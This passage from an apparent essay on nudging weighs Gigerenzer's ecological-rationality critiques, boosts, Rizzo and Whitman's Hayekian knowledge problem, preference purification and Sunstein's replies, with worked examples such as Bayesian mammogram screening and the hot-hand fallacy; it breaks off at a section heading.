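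Skill with numbers doesn't seem to protect people from bias either. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) concluded that certified public accountants were still irrationally biased. In an earlier study, experienced intelligence officers had shown larger framing effects than college students. Gigerenzer objects to calling that irrational, since people whose job is to read between the lines may simply be better at it. The data are consistent with both interpretations.

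*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* calls framing a reliable finding, reported in hundreds of papers, and there is little reason to doubt that. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) add that framing is powerful but not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. Giving patients both figures should therefore reduce the influence of a doctor's wording but may not remove it, which partly supports Sunstein and Thaler.

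### Positive tests and Bayes' rule

Gigerenzer accepts Bayes' rule as a fair test of rationality. It follows from the axioms of probability, so where its conditions hold, a person who keeps breaking it and doesn't learn is reasoning badly.

He doubts that the conditions held in the problem about engineers and lawyers, where the proportions in the group matter only if somebody drew the person at random. The experimenters told participants that this had happened, but they had made the descriptions up. When participants drew the descriptions from an urn themselves, their neglect of the proportions largely disappeared.

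Medical tests are a better case, because there people plainly do go wrong. Suppose that 1 per cent of the women invited for screening have breast cancer, that a mammogram detects 90 per cent of cancers, and that 9 per cent of women without cancer also test positive. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have cancer? It is tempting to say 90 per cent. Bayes' rule gives:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981, or about 9 per cent.

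The same problem is much easier when stated in natural frequencies, which are the counts a person would collect by seeing cases one after another. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, 89 also test positive. So 98 women test positive, and 9 of them have cancer. The counts already reflect how rare the disease is, so the reader doesn't have to factor that in separately.

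Gigerenzer and his colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists a problem of this kind about mammograms. When the problem used conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a positive test given cancer, 21 per cent found the right answer. After the researchers taught them to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies, 87 per cent did. A similar lesson raised the share of correct answers among final-year medical students from 23 to 88 per cent.

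These results refute the claim that nobody can learn Bayesian reasoning, but they don't show that people already reasoned well. Gigerenzer agrees that most people fail such problems when the facts come as conditional probabilities. He blames the format, just as we would blame Roman numerals for making division hard. But before the lesson, about four in five of these gynaecologists would have misjudged what a positive result means. Such a mistake can frighten a patient into a biopsy even if the format is to blame. The doctors' error rate also counts against leaving patients' choices to experts.

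### Splitting savings equally

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of investing that balances expected return against risk. According to Thaler and Sunstein, he ignored it when investing for his own retirement and divided the money equally among the options. Gigerenzer calls this rule 1/N because each of N funds gets an equal share.

Dividing the money equally may have been a good decision. Markowitz's method needs the average return of each fund, how much that return varies, and how each pair of funds moves together. That is 65 figures for 10 funds (10 + 10 + 45) and 1,325 for 50. An investor has to estimate them from past prices, and the calculation will then favour funds that merely happened to do well. Equal division ignores past prices, so it misses any useful information in them but avoids this error. When DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared the two methods, equal division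 did better in six of seven investment situations on standard measures such as the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the return varies.

Gigerenzer expects this result when the market is unstable, there are many funds, and the investor has little past data. Ecological rationality is most convincing in cases like this, where the environment is specified and success is measured in money. The result also answers a careless version of the case for nudging, which assumes that a heuristic is always second best.

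Dividing money equally among the available funds is less helpful to an actual saver. If a pension plan offers four share funds and one bond fund, the saver puts 80 per cent into shares. If it offers four bond funds and one share fund, the saver puts 20 per cent into shares. Whoever draws up the list therefore largely decides how much risk the saver takes, which is the sort of influence Sunstein and Thaler describe. The rule also does not help people decide how much to save or get them to start.

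### The bias bias

Gigerenzer thinks researchers often see a bias where there is only random error, or no error. He calls this the "bias bias". Some of his examples are embarrassing for the field.

One concerns the "hot hand", the belief of basketball players and coaches that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich and colleagues had 26 players take 100 shots each. They reasoned that without a hot hand, hits and misses should be equally common after a run of hits. They found this for all but one player and concluded that the belief was an illusion. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein used the hot hand as an example of an illusion so powerful that people won't consider they might be wrong.

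The researchers were wrong to expect a player with no hot hand to appear to shoot equally well after a streak. Suppose a player takes four shots, each with a 50 per cent chance of going in. Of the 16 equally likely sequences of hits and misses, six contain a shot that follows two straight hits. The proportions of those shots that go in are 1, 1/2, 0, 0, 1 and 0 in the six sequences, which average about 42 per cent. So a player with no hot hand should seem to do worse after a streak, and one who does equally well shows a hot hand. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo reanalysed the original data with this correction and found that the hot hand added 11 percentage points across players, roughly the gap between an average three-point shooter in the NBA and the best one.

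Another example, more relevant to policy, is a well-known study in which 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They seemed to overestimate rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimate common ones, such as heart disease. People have cited this ever since as a reason not to trust the public on risk. Gigerenzer attributes the pattern to regression toward the mean, which appears whenever two measures don't match perfectly. Tall fathers have sons who are shorter than they are, on average, but tall sons also have shorter fathers, so neither fact shows that people are shrinking. Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study and analyzed the data starting from the actual death counts and then from the students' estimates. The apparent bias reversed in the second analysis. Causes that students put at 10 to 100 deaths a year actually killed about 50 to 500 people.

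The students still made large errors, but not all in the same direction. This matters a good deal to the case for nudging, because a push in one direction, such as a campaign to make people worry less about rare dangers, helps those who worry too much but harms those who worry too little. Giving people accurate figures helps both groups.

Some findings of irrationality depend on which questions researchers ask. Asked whether New York or Rome is further south, most people who know the two climates would wrongly say Rome, because warmer cities are usually further south. A quiz full of such questions makes people look overconfident. Juslin and colleagues analysed 130 studies and found that this kind of overconfidence practically disappeared when the questions were a representative sample. Kahneman and Tversky asked whether certain letters appear more often first or third in a word, using five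 consonants that are all, unusually, more common in third place. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues repeated the study with all the consonants, they found no bias towards first place.

Gigerenzer also accuses libertarian paternalists of reporting selectively. To his knowledge, for example, they never mention the experiments by McKenzie's group on what frames convey. The charge is fair, but it could also be made against him. In 2018 he set loss aversion aside based on one review, by Gal and Rucker, which concluded that losses on balance have no more impact than gains.

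The weight of evidence is against that conclusion. Researchers usually measure loss aversion by offering people gambles with an equal chance of winning and losing, and finding how large the possible win must be, relative to the possible loss, before they accept. A person who will risk losing $10 only if they could win at least $20 weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* cites a meta-analysis that puts this ratio between 1.8 and 2.1, but also notes studies that disagree. The shoppers' response to the bag tax is also consistent with loss aversion.

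Other classic results have held up to varying degrees. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* repeats problems that Thaler had used to show that people sort money into separate mental accounts. The finding that two separate small wins seem better than a single win of the same total was almost unchanged. Another finding was that people are less willing to buy a theatre ticket if they have just lost a ticket than if they have lost the same amount in cash. That effect fell from 0.44 to 0.17 on a scale where 0 means no association. In a third problem, people had seemed more willing to travel to save a few dollars on a $15 calculator than on a $125 one. That difference fell from 0.38 to 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero.

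Research on priming fared worse. Psychologists had reported that people who sorted words associated with old age then walked more slowly, but other researchers could not reproduce the result. Kahneman had praised such work in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and according to Gigerenzer, he later admitted that he had endorsed it uncritically. Few nudges rely on such priming, but the episode is a good reason to be wary of any claim that people behave almost entirely automatically.

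### How defenders of nudging answer

Defenders of nudging who have replied to Gigerenzer tend to accept a surprising amount of his view. After a British newspaper described him as having debunked Kahneman, the Behavioural Insights Team wrote that the two men had much in common. The team had used Gigerenzer's research in its own work on children's social care. In its view, Gigerenzer showed that training people and presenting information in a different format can remove errors about risk, while others, "though not necessarily" Kahneman himself, take Kahneman's work to show that the errors can't be corrected. The team denies thinking that people are "dumb". It says that mental shortcuts let us handle a complex world very quickly and only occasionally get us into trouble, and that policymakers can help by making things simpler.

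This is a reasonable account of such a team's daily work, but it is a little weak as a defence of the theory, because the pessimism about education does come from the leading figures. Kahneman wrote that the intuitive part of the mind is "not readily educable", and *Nature* quoted Thaler as saying that our ability to rid people of their biases "is quite limited".

Dhami, al-Nowaihi and Sunstein (2019), in *Heuristics and Public Policy*, also concede part of the objection. They say that people use a toolkit of heuristics under certainty, risk and true uncertainty, and they ask whether people can optimize at all. This is close to Gigerenzer's own language. But they hold that the evidence goes against the assumption that people are Bayesian, and they emphasize that researchers increasingly describe departures from Bayesian reasoning in formal, mathematical terms.

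One of Gigerenzer's better complaints is that "representativeness" and "availability", two of the heuristics Kahneman and Tversky named, were for a long time just labels, vague enough to explain nearly any error after the event. Formal models avoid this problem because they can turn out to be wrong. But Gigerenzer argues that these models, including the one Kahneman and Tversky built around loss aversion, fit old data well but predict new data poorly. He cites a 2014 review by a group of economists that found their predictive power to be close to nil. A model that predicts badly may still describe a real average tendency, but it gives a planner little help in deciding whom to steer.

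### Boosts

If people can learn, the obvious alternative to nudging is to teach them. Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff use the term "boosts" for interventions that build people's skill at making decisions and leave the particular choice to them, such as teaching natural frequencies or a sound rule of thumb for investing. Gigerenzer says that the behavioural science unit in the German chancellery has taken this approach since 2015.

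He contrasts this with the letters that many countries send to women over 50 about mammograms. The letters give a date and place, which works as a default, and often say that screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by 20 per cent. The figure is accurate, but it describes a fall from about 5 deaths to 4 in every 1,000 women over ten years. A woman who reads that she has one chance in 1,000 of benefiting may well decide differently from one who reads "20 per cent". The letters are meant to raise attendance, and they may do so without leaving anyone better informed.

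There is decent evidence that teaching of this kind works. In one study, a two-hour course in natural frequencies raised college students' rate of correct Bayesian answers from 10 to 90 per cent, where it remained three months later. In Beijing, researchers gave 135 schoolchildren Bayesian problems in natural frequencies, and most of the sixth graders and a third of the fifth graders worked out the exact answer. None of the children solved any of the problems when they were given in conditional probabilities. In New Jersey, 25 minutes' training in the law of large numbers noticeably improved how adults and high school students reasoned about everyday problems.

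The longest follow-up that Gigerenzer reports for this training is three months, and it dates from 2001. That is encouraging, since people usually forget how to insert numbers into Bayes' rule much sooner, but a worker makes decisions about a pension over forty years. The test also used problems on paper, so it didn't measure whether the students went on to make better decisions about their own health, which would be the most useful thing to know. Gigerenzer points out that obesity is more common among less educated people, but they differ from others in income and much else, so the comparison can't show what better teaching would do.

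Boosts also work much better for mistakes caused by misunderstanding than for other mistakes. Luke, Sunstein's heart patient, understands why he should take his medicine but forgets to. Similarly, the professors who might never have returned the parking form did not need to learn statistics. For such people, a text message or a good default costs less than any lesson and is more likely to work.

A skill, however, stays with a person when the government changes or when a company starts nudging in the opposite direction. Gigerenzer emphasizes this, and I think his basic point is right, because food and tobacco companies have far more money to spend on steering people than public health departments do.

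In practice the two approaches overlap. Collins (2014), in *Gigerenzer versus nudge*, observes that training doctors to present risks in a particular way is not very different from a typical nudge, since the presentation then influences the patient. It would count as an educative nudge on Sunstein's broad definition. Collins also points out that honest figures would probably reduce attendance at breast screening. Gigerenzer is content with that because he thinks the benefits are small and the harms considerable. His position is harder to hold for a test that does a lot of good and little harm. Somebody who believes in informed choice has to present that test plainly too, even if a more persuasive leaflet would save more lives.

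### Whether a surviving bias does any harm

Even a well-replicated bias justifies paternalism only if it makes people worse off. Gigerenzer, Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig looked for evidence that biases do. In theory, a trader could exploit someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A by charging a small fee for each swap until they were back where they started, but poorer. Gigerenzer reports that they found no case of this in more than 100 studies of such inconsistent preferences. In over 1,000 studies of preference reversals, the reversals and their costs largely disappeared once people got financial feedback or others traded against them. Hundreds of framing studies yielded little evidence that attention to wording makes people worse off.

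He concedes that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that there is none. Most of these experiments took place in laboratories and were not designed to measure health or wealth. Still, anyone who argues from an inconsistency in the laboratory to a need for government help has to show that the inconsistency harms people, and for framing there is little evidence of that. Loss aversion raises a similar problem. It is well established, but a person who avoids gambles because they hate losing money may simply be acting on their preferences rather than making a mistake.

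But the three test cases leave out many of the problems nudges are meant to address. Thaler and Sunstein's list of human failings also included trouble with self-control, and many of their favourite policies deal with delay, forgetting and inattention. Collins, who admires Gigerenzer's work, points out that our well-shaped heuristics haven't stopped us from getting fat, paying for gyms we don't use and failing to save for retirement. He suggests that people now make many decisions outside the environments in which their heuristics developed. This is also an ecological argument, but it supports some intervention.

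Gigerenzer would look first at who profits. After the financial crisis, Deutsche Bank's research arm published an article listing 17 cognitive biases that might help explain it. In 2017 the bank agreed to pay $7.2 billion over its illegal conduct and irresponsible lending. Talk of biases can serve as an excuse, and sometimes the right response is to regulate the seller rather than nudge the buyer. But companies can exploit only weaknesses that exist. Gigerenzer's own example of the screening letters depends on readers misunderstanding "20 per cent", and Sunstein's idea of a behavioural market failure rests on the same observation.

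The best candidates for real harm are therefore fairly mundane, such as overdraft fees. If answering a survey about these fees was enough to help people avoid them, at least some of those who usually pay do so because they haven't thought about them. They lose money, and hardly anyone would say on reflection that they wanted to. A reminder from the bank would help, as would a rule that banks may charge the fee only to customers who have agreed to it in advance.

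## The objection that planners cannot know what people really want

The knowledge problem is the objection that planners lack, and may be unable to get, the facts about individuals that good steering needs. A bank needs to know very little about its customers to be confident that a reminder about overdraft fees will help them, but most steering requires more. A planner who wants people to save the right amount has to know what that amount is for each of them, and critics say that no outsider can find this out. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman have developed the objection furthest, chiefly in their 2020 book *Escaping Paternalism*. They took it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was writing about the planning of whole economies.

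### Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge

In the 1930s and 1940s, economists disagreed about whether a government could plan a whole economy rationally. Hayek argued in a 1945 essay that it could not, because the knowledge it would need, above all "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", exists only in pieces scattered among many people. Prices make it unnecessary to collect this knowledge. Sunstein (2021), in *Hayekian behavioral economics*, gives the example of a television that turns out to be unreliable. Demand for it and its price fall, and other people can respond to the price without knowing what went wrong.

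Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, stress that Hayek was comparing factory owners with planners, not claiming that owners are always right. He thought that owners see the relevant facts directly and bear the losses from their own errors, while a planner does neither. A planner may know an industry's average production cost, but that is little help in judging one plant, whose costs may be quite different. Some of the owner's knowledge is also tacit, meaning that the owner couldn't put it into words. For example, an owner may have a rough sense of how much the plant could quickly raise output before the workers' morale suffered, but a planner couldn't get this from a questionnaire.

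On this view, a behavioural scientist who knows that people tend to give too much weight to the present is like the planner who knows the average cost. Even if the experiments are sound, as Rizzo and Whitman are willing to assume, the scientist still doesn't know whether a particular person has the bias in a particular situation, or how strongly.

The analogy is imperfect because Hayek was largely concerned with how strangers coordinate, and someone choosing a dessert has nobody to coordinate with. An owner who misjudges costs also finds out fairly soon, whereas a worker who saves too little may not find out until 65. Sugden (2021), in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?*, adds that the two sides mean opposite things by a knowledge problem. Hayek meant that the individual knows things the planner cannot know, while behavioural economists mean that the planner knows something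 the individual has missed, such as the real cost of running a car. Both can be true of the same choice, since a regulator may know more than a driver about fuel consumption but much less about what the driver wants from a car.

Sunstein's recent paper on Mill and Hayek helps explain why evidence of human error does not refute the objection. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sunstein on Two Accounts of Freedom* (2026), Mill was "a romantic about choosers", while Hayek emphasized imperfect rationality and trusted markets and traditions that nobody designed. Evidence of error weakens Mill's argument that people know their own affairs best, but not Hayek's, which requires only that planners would do worse.

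### What a planner would need to know

Rizzo and Whitman list the facts a planner would need to have a reasonable chance of improving on people's own decisions. The most basic is people's true preferences, meaning what they would choose if they had all the relevant information, unlimited ability to calculate and enough willpower.

The planner must also know how large each bias is. If a tax on sweets meant to offset present bias is too high, people will eat fewer sweets than is best for them. Economists have tried for decades to measure how steeply people discount the future, but Rizzo and Whitman point out that the estimates "run the gamut".

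Biases can also offset one another. Suppose an exercise class takes 60 units of effort today and brings health benefits worth 80 units later. If someone weights everything later by 0.7, the benefits feel like 56, so they stay at home. Now suppose they are also overconfident and expect benefits of 100. These feel like 70, so they go, which is the right decision. A planner who corrects their overconfidence by giving them accurate figures will lead them to stay at home again.

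Anti-smoking campaigns raise a similar problem. Some research has found that smokers overestimate how dangerous smoking is in general, although other researchers think their estimates are about right. Smokers are also thought to believe that they personally will be spared, and to lack the willpower to quit. If graphic pictures work, they do so by making the harm easy to imagine, which makes it seem more likely than it is. To choose how graphic the pictures should be, a planner would have to know how large each of these errors is and how they combine.

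People also correct themselves in ways that outsiders may miss. Someone whose diet allows dessert only at weekends may look as if they keep breaking it. People talk big decisions over with family and friends, and small groups tend to make fewer errors than individuals. A bias that researchers measured in people deciding alone in a laboratory may therefore be smaller when a couple discusses a pension at home.

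Rizzo and Whitman also worry that steering weakens self-control. They cite a study in which two weeks of practicing self-control in one area improved it in an unrelated one, and infer that people who rely on taxes or nudges will get out of practice. This is one of their weaker arguments, because we can learn little from two weeks of exercises about the effects of living with a default for years, and later attempts to replicate this kind of willpower research have often failed.

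People may respond to steering by changing something else. For example, if they drink fewer sugary drinks, they may eat more, and Rizzo and Whitman say there is no reliable evidence that cutting back on these drinks leads to weight loss. But a planner can investigate this by measuring people's weight instead of how much they drink, so this objection is mainly a reason to measure the right outcome.

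The differences between people are harder to deal with. In a study by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, 29 per cent of participants showed present bias when choosing between sums of money, but 37 per cent showed the opposite, future bias. When the choice was about healthy food, 15 per cent showed present bias, 7 per cent showed future bias and 78 per cent showed neither. A policy that pushed everyone to wait for more money would have worsened more people's bias than it corrected. To judge whether such a policy was better than nothing, a planner would need to know how the biases are distributed across the population and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

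No planner will ever know everything on this list, but a planner would need all of it only to find the best policy for everyone. A modest improvement often requires much less knowledge. Luke's doctor can text him about his medicine without measuring his biases, because Luke has said that he wants to take it and can easily ignore the text. Rizzo and Whitman themselves say that more intrusive policies bear a larger burden of proof. The cafeteria director also wouldn't know her customers' true preferences any better if she left the dishes where they were.

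### Taking 100 now or waiting for 120

Even a planner who had all the facts about a person's behaviour might not be able to tell which of their choices was the mistake. Suppose someone gives full weight to whatever they receive today and multiplies everything later by 0.7, however long the delay. Offered 100 now or 120 next month, they compare 100 with 0.7 × 120 = 84 and take the 100. If both payments are moved a year further off, they compare 0.7 × 100 = 70 with 84 and decide to wait for the 120. When the year is up and the 100 is available today, they will change their mind and take the 100.

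Economists call this inconsistent, because the choice is the same except for the date. But it doesn't follow that taking the 100 is the mistake and that the person truly prefers to wait, as advocates of steering usually claim. A consistent person discounts each month of waiting by the same factor. With a factor of 0.9, the 120 is worth 108 when the 100 is available, so the person waits in both cases. With a factor of 0.7, it is worth 84, so they take the 100 in both cases. The person always waits if the factor is above 100/120, or about 0.83, and always takes the 100 if it is below. We can therefore make the person consistent by changing either of their choices, and we can't tell from the choices alone which one to change.

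In an interview with Shruti Rajagopalan, *The Case Against Nudging and the Paternalistic State*, Whitman gives the example of someone who would rather have $10 today than $11 tomorrow, but would rather have $11 in a year and a day than $10 in a year. He argues that this person may be inconsistent, but that this doesn't give an analyst or a politician the right to decide which trade-off is correct. In their book, Rizzo and Whitman call the step from finding an inconsistency to declaring one preference correct the "non sequitur at the heart of behavioral paternalism", and add that the preference chosen is usually the one with more social approval.

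One argument for siding with patience is that the person wants to wait on every day before the 100 becomes available, and is impatient only on the day itself. But that may also be the day when the person knows most about what they need the money for, especially if the rent is due. Another argument is that many people say they wish they saved more. Whitman replies that people say what they think others want to hear. This is true, but it doesn't show that people who say they wish they saved more are insincere.

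The best evidence of what people really want comes from those who commit themselves in advance, for example by having money deducted from their pay before they can spend it. They have decided which of their preferences should win, so a planner who offers such a scheme doesn't have to decide for them. A planner who favours patience on behalf of people who have made no such commitment is making a value judgement. It may be a good one, since poverty in old age is bad, but it is closer to ends paternalism than to helping people achieve goals they have chosen.

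### Inclusive rationality

Rizzo and Whitman would rather not call either choice irrational. They define inclusive rationality as "purposeful behavior based on subjective preferences and beliefs" within the limits of a person's mind and surroundings. The definition does not require consistent preferences or Bayesian beliefs. In Whitman's example, a person may have no consistent ranking of pizza, hamburgers and spaghetti but still be sure that they prefer all three to sushi. Ranking the three may not be worth the effort.

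Two sympathetic readers thought this went too far. Rajagopalan worried that inclusive rationality rules nothing out, so no evidence could count against it. Till Grüne-Yanoff, one of the originators of boosts, called it Panglossian, after the Voltaire character who believes everything is for the best, because it seems to imply that whatever people do is best for them.

Whitman and Rizzo (2021), in *Inclusive Rationality and Paternalism*, answer that inclusive rationality is a research programme, like the theory of evolution, rather than a single hypothesis. No single observation would refute evolution, but it produces predictions that can fail. Because early marsupials lived in the Americas and later ones in Australia, biologists predicted that Antarctica would hold marsupial fossils of intermediate age, and eventually found them. Inclusive rationality likewise suggests testable questions,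 such as whether people learn from mistakes and whether their self-control tricks work. Scientists should abandon it if it stops producing successful answers.

Whitman and Rizzo also compare economists to the man who looks for his keys under a lamp post because the light is better there. Researchers can easily observe whether choices are consistent, but judging someone's welfare requires knowing their reasons, which are much harder to observe. Because the facts don't prove people irrational, Whitman and Rizzo call themselves agnostic on the question, without claiming that people always choose well.

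When the economist Bryan Caplan pressed Rizzo and Whitman for a concrete counterexample, they accepted in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club* that opioid addiction might be one. The first decision to take the drug may be rational, but addiction may then destroy a person's ability to manage their own behaviour. So their standard allows for failure, at least in principle.

The comparison with evolution is reasonable as far as research goes. It gives scientists a reason to look for sensible explanations of smoking, but it doesn't show that a given smoker has one. Whitman and Rizzo write that "if you look for a reasonable explanation, you'll very often find one", and a critic could fairly say that this is the problem. In a review also titled *Escaping Paternalism*, Dold (2023) finds the same difficulty in the book's procedure for policy. Under this procedure, analysts first look for ways in which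 people already control their own choices, then ask whether people's wish to behave differently is genuine, and only then discuss government paternalism. Because inclusive rationality is so broad, Dold suspects that analysts might never reach the last stage.

Agnosticism is a stronger position, but an agnostic can't say that the smoker is choosing well either. To get from "we don't know" to "leave people alone", Rizzo and Whitman must also assume that interference requires a justification and leaving people alone does not. They supply this premise when they say that policymakers should presume people inclusively rational because the opposite presumption would threaten liberty. That argument depends on how much one values liberty, so people who value it less could accept that planners lack knowledge and still reject the premise.

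### The search for a rational self beneath the errors

Defenders of steering usually claim to know, at least roughly, what people would want without their errors. Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A planner who uses this standard has to work out what people would prefer under those conditions. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this method "preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they argue that it rests on a mistaken picture of the mind.

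They begin with cases where the purified preference is unclear. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who first received the mug and could then sell it valued it at $7.12. Already owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were hungry, than just after lunch. Here too, we can't tell whether the mistake was choosing the Mars bar or choosing a healthy snack such as an apple.

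According to Infante and colleagues, purification makes sense only if each of us contains an "inner rational agent" with a complete and stable set of preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what it wants. They know of no psychological theory that describes such an agent. Psychologists use factors such as attention and hunger to explain why choices vary with the setting, without referring to a hidden set of preferences that stays the same.

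To test the idea, Infante and colleagues invent two characters. Joe goes to Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria and takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all available information. He knows precisely how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he has no formula for weighing one against the other. If his reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he still feels drawn to the dish at the front, as Joe does. Infante and colleagues can think of no principle of sound reasoning that he would violate by taking it. So Joe's choice can depend on the order of the dishes without any error of reasoning, and the cafeteria's director can't discover what Joe "really" wants by imagining him without his errors.

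I find this convincing about the cafeteria, and it applies well to the mug, but as Infante and colleagues recognize, it doesn't apply to everything that planners call a mistake. When several energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest, and we can reasonably assume they would prefer to pay less. Planners also don't need to reconstruct Luke's wish to take his pills.

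Defenders of purification can also do without the inner agent. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, suggests thinking of purified preferences as the ones a person ought to have, given all their desires and commitments, rather than ones already in their head. But she argues that purification still fails for many people, even if we accept the economists' standard of rationality. Someone choosing between a small flat with a short commute and tasteful fixtures, and a large flat near the countryside with a long commute and tacky fixtures, may have desires too vague to settle the matter, and so choose one flat today and the other tomorrow. Rationality may require them to make up their mind, but it doesn't determine which flat they should choose. Until they do, there is no fact for a planner to discover about which flat is better for them by their own standards.

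One response is to accept that planners cannot always rank a person's options. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that a planner should rank two options only if the person makes the same choice between them however they are presented. This rule is cautious and respectful, but it helps little with defaults and the order of dishes, because these change behaviour only where choices depend on presentation. Bernheim and Rangel also suggest ignoring choices that people made when they could not attend to or process the information properly. That would let the planner rank more options, provided that the planner can identify those choices.

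### Sugden's alternative

Sugden thinks economists should stop trying to work out what is good for people with unstable preferences. In a 2004 article and his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he proposed judging institutions by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they may turn out to want and are willing to pay for. This opportunity criterion doesn't require anyone's preferences to be consistent. The person in the example with 100 and 120 is well served if both offers are open, and nobody has to decide which one they truly prefer.

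The criterion also favours policies that leave people to find their own solutions. Sugden prefers a tax on carbon emissions to fuel standards for new cars partly because people can respond to a tax in many ways that no regulator can predict, such as driving less, moving house or keeping their old car for longer.

Sugden's focus on opportunity has less to offer people who overlook their opportunities. A reader whose magazine subscription renews automatically can cancel at any time, so they may have lost no opportunity, even though they are paying for a magazine they no longer read. Some people also want to limit their options, so they put biscuits on high shelves or flush cigarettes down the toilet. Sugden can reply that being able to restrict yourself is also a valuable opportunity, but this answer works well only for people who foresee their temptations.

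### Learning from people who choose well

Sunstein's 2021 essay, *Hayekian behavioral economics*, tries to reduce the knowledge problem without giving up on the correction of errors. He proposes that planners should set aside their own preferences and find out what people choose under good conditions. He turns this into five questions:

1. What do people choose if irrelevant features of the presentation don't affect them?
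2. What do informed people choose?
3. What do people choose when they make an active choice, so that inertia plays no part?
4. What do people choose when they are free of biases such as present bias and unrealistic optimism?
5. What do they choose when they take a broad view and attend to everything that matters?

Some employees might join a pension plan only if their employer enrols them automatically, while others make the same choice whether they have to opt in or opt out. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the second group's choices are a reason to think the first group would want the same.

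Rizzo and Whitman answer each question in turn. They say a default matters because employees may reasonably read it as advice. Informed people also tend to be better educated and better paid, and a low-paid worker might understand pensions perfectly and still need the money now. An active choice removes inertia but leaves every other bias in place. Everyone's attention is limited, so a parent who thinks about a child's school instead of a pension may be using it well. Sunstein sets aside the differences between people by writing, "But suppose that there is no such heterogeneity." Rizzo and Whitman accuse him of "assume-away-tions", a play on "explainawaytions", the word he had borrowed from the economist Matthew Rabin for far-fetched attempts to explain errors away.

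Their point about informed people is a good one, but experimenters can address it by choosing at random whom to inform. Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel did this for Sunstein's main example, the American fuel-economy rules. In 2012 the government estimated the rules' benefits at $633 billion over 15 years. Drivers' savings on fuel made up 84 per cent of that, but they count as a benefit only if buyers overlook them when choosing a car. Allcott and Knittel tested whether buyers do by telling a random group what they could save, in concrete terms such as trips to Hawaii, and quizzing them to make sure they had understood. The information had no significant effect on which cars people bought.

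So Sunstein's method can produce an answer, in this case one unwelcome to the regulators. Sunstein himself cites the study, along with evidence on the other side. After two manufacturers had to correct overstated fuel ratings in 2012, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues found that buyers valued each extra dollar of fuel costs at only 15 to 38 cents. Sugden objects that buyers consider their own experience and their friends' reports as well as the official rating, which they have reason to distrust after such a scandal. Sunstein calls this objection an "explainawaytion", though "a clever one", and says that someone should test it.

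He is right to ask for a test, but explanations that appeal to bias need one too. When Allcott and Knittel's buyers ignored the information, one could still suggest that they had forgotten it by the time they reached the dealer, or hadn't paid much attention to it. Rizzo and Whitman complain that an analyst can always say this about people who don't choose as expected. If planners may add another bias whenever an experiment supports the buyers' choices, the claim that buyers err is as hard to falsify as inclusive rationality.

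Sunstein (2021), in *‘Come on, man!’ On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*, partly retreats in answering his critics, saying that he was describing a view Hayek's followers might hold, not his own. He wouldn't treat people's choices as decisive even when they choose under good conditions, because he cares about human welfare and thinks that respecting choices undermines it in important cases. This moves him some way from the own-lights standard, but it doesn't remove the knowledge problem. A planner who aims at welfare must still know what it consists of for different people, which Sunstein agrees is contentious.

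Otherwise Sunstein appeals to easy cases. If I buy an apple thinking it is an orange, or a car because I wrongly believe it has certain safety features, I have made an error that anyone can see without a theory of hidden preferences. Rizzo and Whitman had already replied to similar examples, such as Jones, who picks the more expensive of two identical radios. They say such cases are obvious because Sunstein has stipulated what Jones knows and wants, which is what a planner has to find out. Their warning is fair for radios and cars, where tastes differ, but it has less force against correcting a false belief, because someone who learns that the car lacks the safety features can still decide to buy it.

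### Fitting the default to the person

Sunstein's answer to the differences between people is to personalise nudges. An employer could set each worker's default savings rate based on age and income, and a website could use a customer's previous choice as the default. He has also written in favour of "choice engines", software that uses data about a person to recommend, say, a health plan or a car. This answers the complaint that a nudge has to be the same for everyone. But Stango and Zinman found that biases varied more within demographic groups than between them, so age and income are a poor guide to who needs correcting. A person's own record is more informative, but it includes their mistakes. If someone takes the 100 every month, a program can predict that they will take it again, but that record doesn't show whether they would like help to wait. A choice engine could find out by asking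 people what they are trying to achieve, but if their aims are vague or conflicting, their answers may depend on how it words the question.

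## The objection that steering people fails to respect them

A planner who knew exactly what each person wanted could still treat people badly in getting them to choose it. Someone tricked by a friend into seeing a doctor may benefit greatly and still resent the trick. Critics can therefore call steering disrespectful without showing that it makes anyone worse off. They complain that it takes away some of people's control over their own thinking, manipulates them, insults them, and deprives them of the chance to learn from their mistakes. Often only one or two of these complaints fit a given nudge. Three examples help to tell them apart: the text message that reminds Luke to take his heart medicine, automatic enrolment in a pension plan, and graphic pictures on cigarette packets.

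### Control over one's own thinking

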